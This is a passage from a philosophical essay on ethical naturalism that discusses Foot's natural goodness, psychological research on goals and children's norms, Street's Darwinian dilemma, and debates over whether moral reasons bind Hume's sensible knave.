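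Naturalists can still use etiological functions to explain how a mental state could have a goal and fail to reach it. That is part of what they need to explain about Clara, who counts her lies as failures. But a swindler's plan also has a goal and can fail, so naturalists need something else to explain why Clara's goal is worth having.

### The wolf that does not join the hunt

The Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot thought we could evaluate living things without considering their evolutionary past. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she built on her former student Michael Thompson's work on how people describe living things. Thompson observes in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness* that cell division counts as reproduction in bacteria but as part of growth in a condor. We can't tell which it is without some idea of how that kind of creature lives.

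Thompson calls the statements that express this idea, such as "cats have four legs" and "wolves hunt in packs", *natural-history judgments*. They can be true even when most members of the species don't fit them. It is true that human beings have 32 teeth, for example, though most people have lost some. These judgments describe a species rather than particular animals, but we use them to judge particular animals, and by that standard a cat with three legs has a *natural defect*.

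Some departures from the pattern don't matter. A blue tit without the usual blue patch on its head can live perfectly well. Foot therefore counts a missing feature as a defect only if the feature plays a part in the life of the species, which for plants and animals means development, self-maintenance and reproduction. Her reasoning about a wolf that eats with its pack but does not help to hunt runs as follows.

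1. Wolves hunt in packs.
2. Hunting in packs plays a part in how wolves feed themselves and survive.
3. This wolf does not join the hunt.
4. So this wolf is defective.

Levy (2009) explains in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness* that Foot thinks there is something wrong with a lazy wolf, even if it is well fed and healthy and never suffers for its laziness. She thinks the same of a honeybee that doesn't dance.

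Foot applies the same structure to human virtues and vices. People depend on one another and need some way to get others to do things for them. Promising meets this need, so someone who breaks her promises is defective as a human being even when she gains by it. Clara's lie to a stranger fits this model better than it fits Railton's account of what is good for *her*, because the lie is a failure even if the stranger never finds out, just as the lazy wolf is defective even if the pack never notices.

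Rosalind Hursthouse gives a fuller list of ends in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks human life has four: survival, reproduction, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. The lazy wolf fails at the fourth. Each species has its own way of pursuing its ends, and the human way is to use reason. Foot similarly says that animals go for the good things they see, while human beings "go for what they see as good". She regards vices as defects in how people respond to reasons, which is why we blame a liar but not a three-legged cat.

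### Which human ends?

If a good wolf does what wolves characteristically do, it seems a good human being should do what human beings characteristically do. But people also fight wars over ideologies, ruin their environment and reserve most of their kindness for family and friends. Neo-Aristotelians such as Foot and Hursthouse must explain why these habits don't set the standard for a good human life.

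Looking more closely at biology makes the problem worse. Millum argues that Foot should replace her idea of function with Millikan's, because biologists can test claims about selection. For example, male crickets give their mates parcels of food, and experiments indicated that in most species the parcels serve to prolong mating rather than feed the young. He then asks how honest evolution would make us. Natural selection does not make deer as fast as possible, because extra speed would use up energy reserves and take time to grow. Similarly, people who never kept promises would lose the benefits of cooperation, but people who always kept them would miss chances to gain by cheating. To reproduce most successfully, people would keep promises to friends and business partners and break them to strangers they will not meet again.

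On this account, Clara functions well when she deceives the stranger, and we would have to criticise people morally for failing to take advantage of the vulnerable. Millum concludes that a good human being is not just a well-functioning one in the biological sense. His evolutionary story is very simple, as he admits, and selection may have made people more honest than he supposes. But the argument doesn't depend on the details, because any match between what spread our ancestors' genes and what is right would be a matter of luck.

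Foot rejects the starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she says that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but choosing not to have them isn't a defective choice, because human good differs from plant and animal good. This answers Millum if evaluations of wolves and people can share a logical form while appealing to different ends. But then she can no longer rely on survival and reproduction to say what human ends are.

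Neo-Aristotelians usually appeal to practical reason at this point. They say that ideological wars are not part of a good human life, because a person who reasoned well would not fight them. But if reasoning well means reasoning as a good person does, the argument is circular. If we can say what good reasoning is without mentioning human life, the argument no longer depends on facts about our species. Kant would then seem to have been right that ethics rests on the form of practical reason, not on the form of human life.

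### Four replies

Foot replies that good reasoning depends on the species. Human beings who ignore what human beings need are not reasoning well, whatever might be true of other rational creatures. She had listed some of these needs in an earlier article on euthanasia, including the support of a family or community, enough to eat, rest at night and hope for the future. These needs give her account of practical reason some definite content, even though it is circular. But a slaveholder could agree with the list and still deny that his slaves' needs give *him* a reason to do anything. Lenman raised the same difficulty for Boyd.

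Foot would say that the slaveholder has a mistaken theory of reasons. Her example is a farm boy from the Sudetenland who chose to die rather than serve in the SS. She thinks we should reject any theory that makes his choice look irrational. In her view, we should decide what counts as practical rationality partly by asking what a good will would be, rather than starting from a theory based on desires or self-interest. This argument is reasonable to use with someone who admires the boy, but it can't persuade anyone who thinks he was a fool.

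Hursthouse gives up the idea that we discover natural goodness by applying biology. Neo-Aristotelians who follow her can still say that a good person is a human organism with certain mental characteristics, which involves nothing supernatural or non-natural. Her four ends also seem to somewhat limit what counts as a virtue, since a trait that made people miserable and broke up their communities would be hard to defend. But they give us no way to choose between them when they conflict, and no reason to include outsiders in the group that must function well. If only ethical reflection can settle these questions, scientific methods can't discover the facts about goodness, and on the usual definition those facts are not natural.

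John McDowell accepts this result. In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), he imagines a wolf that has acquired reason. It knows that wolves hunt in packs, but it can now ask why it shouldn't doze through the hunt and take its share anyway. If it is told that wolves need to cooperate, it still has to decide what to do. For McDowell, the virtues are natural only in the sense that they belong to human nature, which he does not regard as a subject for scientific investigation.

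McDowell seems to suppose that Foot wanted to justify ethics "from outside", and Thompson replies that she did not, or at least should not have. There could be a species whose members reasoned only about how to get what they wanted, and another whose members also considered prudence but not justice. We know that we are not like them because we take justice to be a reason for acting, and doing so is part of what makes us the kind of creature we are. Thompson accepts that our confidence in such reasons must at some level be groundless. But people also commonly take an insult to be a reason for revenge. If taking something as a reason helps to make it one, Thompson needs to explain why this holds for justice and not for revenge. He can't find the explanation by looking more closely at human life, because he says that we don't learn the validity of justice in that way.

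Micah Lott makes the relation to nature less direct. On his reading of Foot, human nature sets standards for our reasoning but does not tell us what to do. What people see as good always depends on some conception of how human beings live, and part of moral reflection is making that conception explicit and criticising it. Clara could ask, for example, whether a life in which nobody trusts anyone would be good for creatures who depend on each other. Lott concludes that ethics is autonomous, meaning it does not reduce to any other subject, and that Foot's view is compatible with irreducible normative facts. He has also argued that neo-Aristotelians should stop claiming to be naturalists. Parisa Moosavi disagrees, because Foot places human beings within the biological order and holds that good ethical reasoning tracks what it is to be good as a living thing of a certain kind.

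This dispute is partly about the word "naturalism", but Lott's reading also affects what Foot can explain. On his reading, Clara's ideal is about how human beings should live, and she can criticise both her own desires and the habits of the people around her. She can do this because the capacity to reason about such things is characteristic of human beings, as wings are of doves. Thompson thinks it more reasonable to suppose that our capacity for language came from Darwinian evolution than that people invented it over the course of history, and he treats practical reason as part of our nature in the same way. Neither he nor Foot tries to explain how a child who merely wants things comes to judge some of them worth wanting.

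## Whether psychology can explain how ideals form

Clara's ideal of honesty seems to draw on several abilities that psychologists have studied separately. She pursues a goal, works out how to reach it, and holds herself to a standard she can fail to meet. If naturalists could explain these abilities and how they combine, they would know a good deal about how a creature that merely wants things could come to judge some of them worth wanting.

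### Goals and habits

A rat that presses a lever may be trying to get food, or it may be repeating a movement that food has usually followed. Experimenters can find out which by making the rat dislike the food. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a procedure in which the rat first learns to press the lever and then look in a food tray. The experimenters next create the dislike by pairing the food with poison. Then they let the rat press again, usually without delivering food, so that it can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to food it dislikes. If it presses less, it must be connecting the lever with the food and the food with its new dislike.

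After moderate training, rats press a lever less once the food it delivers has gone bad, but after much longer training they keep pressing. So a movement can begin as an action with a goal and become a habit.

Researchers have had trouble producing the second result in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if experimenters have not really made the outcome worthless, someone who keeps working for it may seem to act from habit when she is still pursuing something she wants.

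The rat experiments give naturalists a better account of goals than the cyberneticians had. Bedau's marble would roll to the bottom of its bowl whether or not the bottom had any value to it, but a moderately trained rat presses less when the food loses its appeal. This still isn't much like having an ideal. On days when Clara doesn't want to be honest, honesty has lost its appeal for her, as the food has for the rat. A creature that acted only from present goals and habits would then either stop being honest or continue out of habit. Clara often does stop, but she counts this as a failure, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the rat thinks it ought to have kept pressing.

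### Planning for a reward

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a game in which a player who plans ahead will choose differently from one who repeats whatever has paid off. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. In every round, a player chose one of two symbols, which took her to one of two coloured screens. Each symbol led to its usual screen 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. On the screen she reached, she chose between two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so players had to keep learning.

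Suppose a player picks the symbol that usually leads to the green screen, lands on the yellow one by chance, and wins. If she just repeats choices that won, she will pick the same symbol again. If she plans, she will be more inclined to pick the other symbol, since it leads to yellow more often. If the win raises the value she expects from the yellow screen by 10 points, the value she expects from the symbol she chose rises by 3 points, and the value she expects from the other rises by 7.

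People did some of each. Winning made players more likely to repeat their first choice, but this effect depended on whether they had reached the screen in the usual way, as it would if they were planning. Daw and colleagues modelled the value of each symbol to a player as a weighted average:

value = *w* × (value from planning) + (1 − *w*) × (value from past rewards).

The median player gave planning a weight of 39% and past rewards 61%. Brain scans suggested that planning and learning from reward are not entirely separate processes. Activity in the ventral striatum, which neuroscientists had associated with simple learning from reward, reflected both, in about the proportions that best explained the players' choices.

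The exact percentages are a poor guide to how much people plan in everyday life. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022), which reanalyses several sets of data from the task, notes that the original version gave players no real incentive to plan. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises the possibility that people who seem to be repeating rewarded choices are instead carrying out learned sequences of actions. Neither point is evidence against the claim that people can plan, which hardly anyone doubts.

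For a naturalist, the bigger limitation is that the experimenters chose the goal. The players already wanted money and never had to ask whether it was worth having. This kind of planning can't explain why Clara decided to become more honest, though it can explain why she asks a friend to challenge her stories once she has that goal.

### Children who correct a puppet

By the age of three, children object when someone breaks a rule they have only just learned. *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) reports a study in which children learned games with invented names. In one, "daxing", the player used a wooden bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. An experimenter also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet, Max, announced that he would dax, and tipped the board. In a control condition, the experimenter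 presented both actions as equally acceptable, and Max tipped the board without claiming to play a game.

The study included 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. The three-year-olds often told Max that the game didn't go like that, but they did this much less often in the control condition. The two-year-olds rarely used such language, but when the researchers also counted simple commands, such as telling Max to take the stick, both age groups objected more when he had made a mistake. So the children were not just expressing a preference for the bat.

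In a second study, another 24 three-year-olds all learned a game with building blocks. Max then ignored the game and built something with the blocks. The children protested more if he had said he was going to play than if he had said he was going to build. Twenty-four two-year-olds who learned simpler games showed a similar difference, though again these children hardly used normative language.

This is better evidence of normative thought than imitation would be, since a child can copy an adult without thinking there is a right way to act. But Max had said he was going to play, so the children may have been helping him do what he was trying to do, as one might tell a man that he is putting his key in the wrong lock. In a follow-up study by Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, the rules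 depended on location, so an ordinary use of an object was fine in one place and a mistake in another. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) review this and related work and conclude that two- and three-year-olds already understand that the rules of simple games apply to anyone who plays.

Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, ask how much children's protests can reveal about what they understand. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello themselves suggest that young children may grasp that a game has rules before they see that the rules could have been different. They also note that games may be a special case, because a child can understand one without understanding much else about society. Property, by contrast, makes little sense without many other legal and economic ideas.

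The experiments show that something like a standard appears very early, and that children apply it to behaviour that does them no harm. In this respect the children go some way beyond the rat. But they are defending rules that an adult has just taught them, and Grueneisen (2019) cites evidence that preschoolers readily infer arbitrary rules just from watching adults. Anyone who learns standards so easily from the people around her will tend to share them, and we still need to explain how she could come to reject one.

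### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard gave an evolutionary account of norms in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He distinguishes *accepting* a norm from being *in its grip*. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, many people kept giving what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. On Gibbard's reading, they accepted that it was wrong to hurt the victim but were in the grip of a norm of doing what one is told.

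Gibbard holds that accepting a norm is roughly being disposed to speak up for it in open discussion and to let what one says there guide one's actions. He suggests that this capacity evolved with language because it helped people coordinate. Our ancestors could talk about situations they were not in, such as sharing the next kill, and agree on what to do before a fight broke out. This worked only if people tended to act on what they had agreed and put pressure on each other to be consistent.

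Like Copp's idea of subscribing to a norm, this allows Clara to fail by her own standard when she wants to lie. She would defend honesty if a friend asked, but a different motive takes over when she is late and embarrassed.

Gibbard, an expressivist, thinks that to call an act rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. A moral naturalist can use his psychological account of accepting norms and still claim that some norms are correct, but the account does not help her determine which.

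### Imagining possible futures

In *Homo Prospectus* (2016), Railton, the psychologists Martin Seligman and Roy Baumeister, and the philosopher Chandra Sripada put more weight on imagination. They argue that possible futures guide people's behaviour more than past rewards do. People constantly simulate what they might do and what would come of it, and their emotional responses to the imagined results serve as evaluations. Experience can make these evaluations more accurate, much as it improves people's predictions.

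This improves on Railton's earlier wants/interests mechanism, in which Lonnie had to drink the milk before his desires could change. Clara can imagine her best friend finding out about her lies, and the dread she feels may change what she wants before anything goes wrong. She can also imagine a kind of friendship she has never seen and be attracted to it. So the theory can explain how someone could form an ideal that nobody around her lives up to.

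Imagination doesn't explain as well why the imagined future becomes a standard, since Clara may also enjoy imagining herself as a smoother liar. The most promising naturalist account probably combines the two theories. Imagination would give Clara the content of her ideal, and she would come to accept it as a norm by having to defend it to other people or to herself.

### Children who refuse meat

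If norms evolved to help people coordinate, it may seem odd that anyone resists her own group. Gibbard's partial answer is that people who have to defend their norms must appeal to reasons, and someone can use a group's reasons to criticize its practices. For example, members of a community that condemns cruelty may come to see that something they all do is cruel.

The psychologists Karen Hussar and Paul Harris studied children who seem to have done this. In *Children Who Choose Not to Eat Meat* (2010), they interviewed children aged six to ten who had become vegetarians although their families ate meat. They all gave animal suffering as a reason, unlike vegetarian children from vegetarian families. But they did not condemn other people for eating meat. In a second study, children thought eating meat was wrong only for someone who had made a moral commitment not to.

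So quite young children can reject their family's practice for moral reasons and hold themselves to a standard that they don't impose on others. Their tolerance fits Gibbard's account less well, because a norm that someone applies only to herself does little to coordinate a group. Clara's ideal is similar, since she is much more troubled by her own lies than by other people's. But the study doesn't show that the children still wanted to eat meat, so it is evidence about ideals that oppose a group, not ones that also oppose a person's desires.

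### Street's dilemma

A successful explanation of ideals might make it harder to believe that any of them are correct. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that realists cannot explain how natural selection is related to the truth about value. Like Gibbard, she says her conclusions depend on evolutionary speculation being roughly right.

Street thinks natural selection worked mainly on simple tendencies that we share with other animals. A chimpanzee may feel that another's help calls for help in return, without being able to put the feeling into words or question it. The ability to reflect on such feelings came much later, and Street accepts that people sometimes use it to reject them. But she thinks even our considered judgments would have been very different if we had evolved more like lions, whose males kill cubs that are not their own.

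1. Natural selection has greatly influenced which things people judge to be good, right or worth doing.
2. A realist must say either that this influence had no relation to the truth about value or that it had some relation.
3. If it had none, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if most of our judgments were true.
4. If it had some, the realist must say that our ancestors left more descendants *because* they could recognise truths about value.
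5. But there is a better explanation. Judging that one should look after one's children makes one more likely to do so, and this leaves more descendants whether or not the judgment is true.
6. So realists must either accept that most of our judgments are probably false or rely on a poor scientific hypothesis.

Street calls the explanation in step 5 the *adaptive link account*, since the judgments link circumstances to useful responses, as a reflex links touching a hot surface to pulling the hand away. It is simpler than the realist's *tracking account* because it doesn't rely on truths about value. It also explains judgments that many of us now think are false, such as the judgment that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of one's own group.

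A realist may hope that people have corrected their evolved judgments by reflecting on them. Street replies that we can test a value only against other values, so if selection distorted all of them, the values we use to make corrections are distorted too.

### Which naturalists should worry?

If goodness is a natural property such as the meeting of human needs, naturalists seem able to explain why the ability to detect it benefited creatures, just as the ability to detect fires and cliffs did. Street grants this, but asks how we know that goodness is *that* natural property. Cornell realists such as Sturgeon and Brink say we learn this by developing our best moral theory, which starts from the moral judgments we already make. But selection influenced those judgments, so Street's dilemma applies to them too. It is even less likely that our ancestors left more descendants because they could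 tell which natural property goodness is.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats existing moral judgments as data, as Boyd does. But Street's argument applies to fewer naturalists than one might expect, because she counts a theory as realist only if it makes value independent of all our evaluative attitudes, including desires. Railton's account of a person's good is antirealist by this definition. If Ann changed so much that even a fully informed Ann would no longer want her actual self to want a long life, a long life would no longer be part of her good.

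Street gives an antirealist account even of the badness of pain. Some patients on certain drugs say they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. Suppose a patient came to enjoy the sensation. If it still counts as pain, it is hard to believe that he has a reason to stop it. If it counts as pain only while he feels an urge to be rid of it, its badness depends on an attitude. A hedonist can accept this, since she denies only that the badness of pain depends on anyone's opinion of it.

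Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, observes that almost all naturalists base value only on desires and experiences, so they could accept Street's argument without worry. He thinks she avoids this result by asking a further question. When a utilitarian says that acts are right because they satisfy people's preferences, Street asks whether that claim is itself true because of our attitudes. If it isn't, the utilitarian is a realist and faces the dilemma. But Berker argues that Street's own theory faces the same challenge, because she can't defend her view of what ultimately makes normative claims true without relying on judgments that evolution influenced. He thinks this leaves the old problem of how to justify our most basic ways of thinking without using them, and that evolution adds little to it.

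### Copp's answer and Street's reply

Copp tries to answer Street without denying the adaptive link account. According to *Darwinism and Moral Realism*, he proposes a *quasi-tracking* account, on which evolved moral beliefs tend to come fairly close to the truth even though selection did not favour them for being true. He relies on his theory that moral truths are about which code would best help a society meet its needs. Roughly, tendencies to return favours and resent cheats spread because they helped our ancestors cooperate, and a code calling for cooperation would also help a society meet its needs. It would then be no coincidence that people who inherited those tendencies have moral beliefs that are often roughly right.

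Sterelny and Fraser (2017) similarly take moral facts to be facts about cooperation, but think evolution vindicates our moral opinions only in part. Copp's account also allows that some of our moral opinions are mistaken, as it must if hostility to outsiders is both evolved and wrong. But he may not be able to call this hostility an error in every case. If it helped a society meet its own members' needs, the best code for that society might include it.

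Street replied that Copp's theory is not realist in the sense she was attacking. As Berker reports, she sometimes requires a realist to believe in truths about what people have reason to do *simpliciter*, meaning not just according to some standard. Copp says what the best social code requires, which leaves open whether anyone has a reason to follow it. If Copp adds that everyone has a reason to follow it whatever they care about, Street can ask how evolution could have enabled us to recognise this.

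Berker thinks this definition of realism is mistaken, because people can believe in mind-independent normative facts without believing in an overall "ought". Copp already seems willing to do without an overall "ought" when morality conflicts with self-interest. He can therefore accept Street's description of his theory, but then he has explained only how people could know what morality requires, not how they could know that they have reason to comply. *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* argues that the naturalist response to Street is also problematic, including its claim that selection favoured normative dispositions for their reliability.

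### If we knew the whole history

Suppose scientists could trace every cause of Clara's ideal, from the evolution of language to a conversation she had last spring. This would answer the request for its causal history and show that she could form it without the teleological laws Nagel proposed. But non-naturalists, expressivists and error theorists could all accept the same history.

How Clara came to admire honesty could still affect whether she should trust that ideal. If she learned that a strict grandmother had frightened her into it, and that she would have admired honesty however much harm it did, she would have a reason to reconsider it, though not proof that she was wrong. She would probably begin by asking what her lies do to her friends. Her concern for her friends also has a history, and knowing that history would not tell her whether they are worth caring about.

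## Whether values must bind people whatever they want

Clara cares about her friends, so the harm her lies do them gives her a reason to be honest. The philosopher David Hume imagined a harder case, a "sensible knave" who generally keeps the rules but cheats whenever he can safely profit. Most people think it is wrong for the knave to cheat. Naturalists and their critics disagree most sharply over whether it could be wrong if he has no reason to stop.

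### The knave and the amoralist

In Railton's version, the knave understands justice well. He agrees with Hume that just practices serve the general welfare, and he knows that most people's lives would be worse without them. His schemes even require him to distinguish just people from those who only seem just. He thinks moralists have spread myths about justice, such as that it is its own reward. These myths don't make him doubt that justice exists, just as their myth that the rich are never truly happy doesn't make him doubt that wealth exists. He can sincerely admit that his attitude is unjust and add, "But what is that to me?"

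On Railton's reading, Hume held that any moral fact would give every rational being a reason to act, whatever that being wanted. Railton thinks reasons depend on a person's ends, so if Hume were right, there would be no moral facts. Railton rejects Hume's claim instead. He agrees that valuing something involves being drawn to it, since we would not believe a man who said he valued honesty but never felt any urge to be honest. But the knave can judge by the standards of justice without valuing it, as someone who hates opera can tell which singers are in tune.

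Railton compares morality with logic. Suppose a man has confused two old acquaintances, and as a result two of his most trivial beliefs contradict each other. Logically, he ought not to hold both. But finding the contradiction would take enormous effort and do him no good, so he may have no good reason to look for it. Contradictions are still false whatever anyone wants, so logic is not arbitrary even though he can ignore it. Similarly, Railton says, moral conduct is rational from an impartial point of view whether or not it suits a particular person. He thinks people care deeply about justifying themselves from such a point of view, and cites those who have died for religions and ideologies that claimed to provide one.

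The comparison shows that a standard can apply to someone who has no reason to meet it. It is less helpful about blame, because nobody resents the man for his buried contradiction, whereas people resent the knave and demand that he change. It is odd to make this demand while agreeing that he has no reason to change.

Railton suspects that people insist on universal reasons because they fear that morality would otherwise lose its authority. If duties required reasons, people could escape their duties by having bad enough desires. Railton answers that duties don't require reasons, so knavish desires excuse nobody. He could have given the knave a very weak reason to be just, because justice might conceivably benefit him, but he says that this would make Hume's claim uninteresting. This is why Schroeder, who does want everyone to have moral reasons, needs those reasons to be weighty.

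*Externalists* such as David Brink think there could be an amoralist, someone who judges that an act is wrong but is not at all motivated to avoid it. *Internalists* think that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must be at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. In *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, Lenman calls Brink's *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) the most significant recent defence of externalism. He adds that internalism is more plausible if it allows for exceptions such as moral weakness.

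Internalists often say that the amoralist judges only that *other people* call an act wrong. Brink replies that we can imagine someone who thinks that other people are right about what morality demands and still doesn't care. We also treat "why should I be moral?" as a serious question, not a sign that the speaker has misunderstood the word. Brink calls externalism "the appropriate way to represent the practical or action guiding character of morality", a claim that Bartkowiak quotes and disputes in *The Role of Internalism in Moral Theory*. Brink thinks that how far morality moves people and gives them reasons depends on what it requires and what people are like.

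Michael Smith objected that externalists misdescribe good people. When a good woman changes her mind about what is right, her motives change too, and Smith thinks an externalist can explain this only by saying she has a general desire to do whatever is right. But someone who helps her friend out of that desire seems to have "one thought too many". *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge* answers that externalists can say a good person also cares directly about things like justice. That seems correct, since a person can want to do what is right and also want not to deceive her friend.

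This defends Brink's account of motivation but leaves open whether the amoralist has a reason to act differently. Copp, himself a naturalist, complained in *Moral realism: facts and norms* (1991) that Brink could not explain the normativity of moral judgments, or answer a nihilist who denies that anything is morally required.

### Joyce on gladiators and phlogiston

Richard Joyce agrees with Railton that a person's reasons depend on her desires and interests, but he concludes that nobody has any moral obligations. In one of his examples, the Romans force a man named Celadus to fight as a gladiator. Under the rules, gladiators ought not to throw sand in an opponent's eyes. Celadus is a gladiator, so the rule applies to him even though he never agreed to it. But throwing sand may save his life, and the rule gives him no reason to hold back. Joyce thinks that moral claims are supposed to give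 people reasons even when their desires and interests don't.

1. If someone morally ought to do something, she ought to do it whatever her desires and interests are.
2. If she morally ought to do it, she has a reason to do it.
3. So if she morally ought to do it, she has a reason to do it whatever her desires and interests are.
4. There are no such reasons.
5. So there is nothing that anyone morally ought to do.

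Railton accepts steps 1 and 4 and rejects step 2. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Joyce regards reasons of this kind as a "non-negotiable commitment" of moral language, so we would not understand someone who did without them as making moral claims. If Joyce is right, the social standards Railton describes could exist but would not be morality.

In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), Joyce compares moral language with talk of phlogiston, a substance that early chemists believed burning things released. When chemists found that burning uses up oxygen, they concluded that phlogiston did not exist. They did not decide that it was real but stayed in the burning object, because being released in burning was too central to the idea of phlogiston.

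People sometimes keep a concept after giving up a belief that seemed central to it. Before Einstein, almost everyone assumed that if two events happen at the same time for one observer, they do so for every observer. Physicists now reject this, but they haven't concluded that no two events are ever simultaneous, because simultaneity relative to an observer serves most of the same purposes. Railton offers his reforming definitions in this spirit. Whether he or Joyce is right depends on how much of what people do with moral language they could still do if they stopped believing in reasons that bind everyone. They could still criticise institutions, teach children and settle disputes, but they could no longer tell the knave that he was overlooking a reason.

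Paul Bloomfield's *Error Theory and the Concept of Morality* argues that Joyce and other error theorists assume a modern and peculiarly social conception of morality, on which it requires people to act against their own interests. They then insist that its demands are inescapable and point out that only magic could make them so. An older tradition in ethics begins by asking how to live well, which makes it easier to see why everyone has a reason to be virtuous. But its defenders must still show that the knave's life goes badly *for him*. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Joyce's later book *Morality: From Error to Fiction* repeats his arguments against naturalism and defends treating morality as a fiction.

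### How many people have reasons to be moral?

In *Naturalizing Moral Naturalism*, Isserow (2023) thinks naturalists can concede that some people have no reason to be moral, provided they show how unusual those people are. She compares "human beings have reason to be moral" with "elephants care for their young". Mothers in zoos and circuses reject or kill their calves surprisingly often, but the generalisation is still true because it reflects how elephants live. Calves mature slowly, depend on milk for years, and are usually born one at a time.

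Isserow bases her claim about human beings on their emotions, their dependence on one another and their need for a good reputation. Even infants show concern for others. The angrier people are, the more they will give up to punish mistreatment, and guilt prompts them to repair relationships they have damaged. Many say they would rather suffer amputation or even death than have a badly tarnished reputation. If reasons depend on what people care about, these findings suggest that most people have substantial reasons to behave morally.

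She thinks this applies to the knave too. He needs friends, partners and colleagues, and plans to keep them by merely seeming honest. But people are rather good at predicting who will cooperate, especially among their acquaintances, and emotions such as guilt are hard to fake, so the best way for him to get a reputation for honesty is to be honest.

An *outsider*, by contrast, feels no guilt, does not care what anyone thinks and is content to live alone. Isserow accepts that an outsider has no reason to be moral. We may need to restrain her, and can truthfully call her a villain, but there is no point in trying to convince her. Isserow suggests that we wrongly credit outsiders with moral reasons because we usually understand other people by assuming that they are like us.

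Powerful people are a more troublesome exception. Isserow observes that Elon Musk's careless remarks have lowered his companies' share prices, so even he depends on other people's opinions. Louis XIV was not subject to market pressure of this kind. Isserow thinks such people have reasons to be moral, but adds that if they don't, we could treat them as unrepresentative of how human beings relate to one another. That may save the generalisation, but moral criticism matters most when the person criticised can do great harm without suffering for it.

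Her argument also supports having an honest character better than it supports telling the truth on a particular occasion. She replies that good acts help people stay good, while people who override their guilt find it easier to do so again. This gives Clara some reason not to lie to the stranger who will never find out, but a weak one, since one more lie would hardly change Clara's character. The reason also has nothing to do with the stranger.

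Isserow uses these findings to question Joyce's second step. Ordinary people might assume that moral reasons are fairly common, that they are widespread, that they are widespread because of deep and stable causes, that everyone has them, or that everyone *necessarily* has them. She doubts that ordinary moral thought distinguishes clearly between these assumptions, and she thinks naturalists can account for the third. She may be right, but the evidence she cites concerns what motivates people, not what they mean by "wrong". To test Joyce's claim, researchers would have to describe a cheat who has nothing to lose and ask people separately whether he is acting wrongly and whether he has a reason to stop. If most people said yes to the first and no to the second, that would count against Joyce's claim.

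### What etiquette lacks

Suppose we agree that moral standards apply to the knave whatever he wants. Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that the same is true of etiquette. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person invitation, and a guest who thinks this rule is nonsense still breaks it if she replies in the first person. Yet etiquette, like chess, doesn't seem to really bind someone who doesn't care about it.

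McPherson (2017), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, calls what all these standards share *generic* normativity and contrasts it with authority. Foot's example shows that a rule can apply regardless of desire and still lack authority. McPherson adds that a rule might have authority even if whether it applies to people depends on what they want. Humeans like Schroeder think that all authority comes from desires, and even if they are wrong, they don't seem to have misunderstood the word "authority".

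McPherson explains authority with an example. You conclude that morality requires you to stay and help someone, but prudence requires you to take the money and run. You are torn, and you ask what you ought to do. You want an answer that would settle the choice. You can't be asking what you *morally* or *prudentially* ought to do, because you think you already know, and learning what honour requires would only give you something else to consider. McPherson calls the concept in your question the "practical ought". He proposes to analyse it through the activity of choosing non-arbitrarily, which he thinks has its own norms.

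Sceptics about an overall "ought", whose view Copp could accept, think there is no further question about what we ought to do overall. McPherson objects that this makes the question you agonise over empty. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, acknowledge that whether authority exists is controversial and that some philosophers cannot make sense of the idea. Wodak (2018), in *Mere formalities*, describes sceptics who deny that authority is possible. Jack Woods argues in *Authority of Formality* that morality and etiquette have the same structure. On his view, both give us reasons because we treat them as guides to behaviour, which puts them "in force" for us.

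If Woods is right, the knave can't complain that morality is only like etiquette, because every other standard is like etiquette too. Railton could still explain well why morality matters more to most of us, since injustice makes people's lives much worse than bad manners do. But anyone who thinks the person in McPherson's example is asking a real question will want to know what could answer it, and Railton can say only that the answer depends on that person's ends.

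### Rival concepts of "ought"

Matti Eklund raises a problem for anyone who thinks that some standard really has authority. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), he considers communities like those of Earth and Moral Twin Earth, but supposes that their words do refer to different properties. He asks whether anything could make it right to live by our concept rather than theirs.

This question is surprisingly hard to state. For example, a community that uses "ought" and one that uses "ought-twin" may each be able to say truly, in its own sense of the word, that it ought to use its own concept. It doesn't help to ask which concept is *better*, or which one we have most *reason* to use, because the other community may have rival versions of those words too.

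Eklund's *ardent realists*, who think that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others, need to rule out this kind of tie. One possibility he explores is that a concept's role in deliberation fixes what it refers to, so that two concepts with the same role could not refer to different properties. This would remove the rival concept, but someone would have to explain why that role attaches to one property and no other. Naturalists who say that "ought" refers to whichever property guides a community's deliberation must instead allow that concepts with the same role could refer to different properties, since different properties could guide different communities.

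An externalist like Brink might try to avoid the problem by saying that moral knowledge doesn't guarantee motivation. Clarke-Doane replies that this confuses motivation with deliberation. Someone who knows what she ought to do in both senses of "ought" may be highly motivated and still not know which sense to follow. He also suggests that people may not need normative knowledge to decide what to do. For example, a woman who sees her friend drowning can decide to rescue him without first asking whether she ought to.

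### Reasons that come with being an agent

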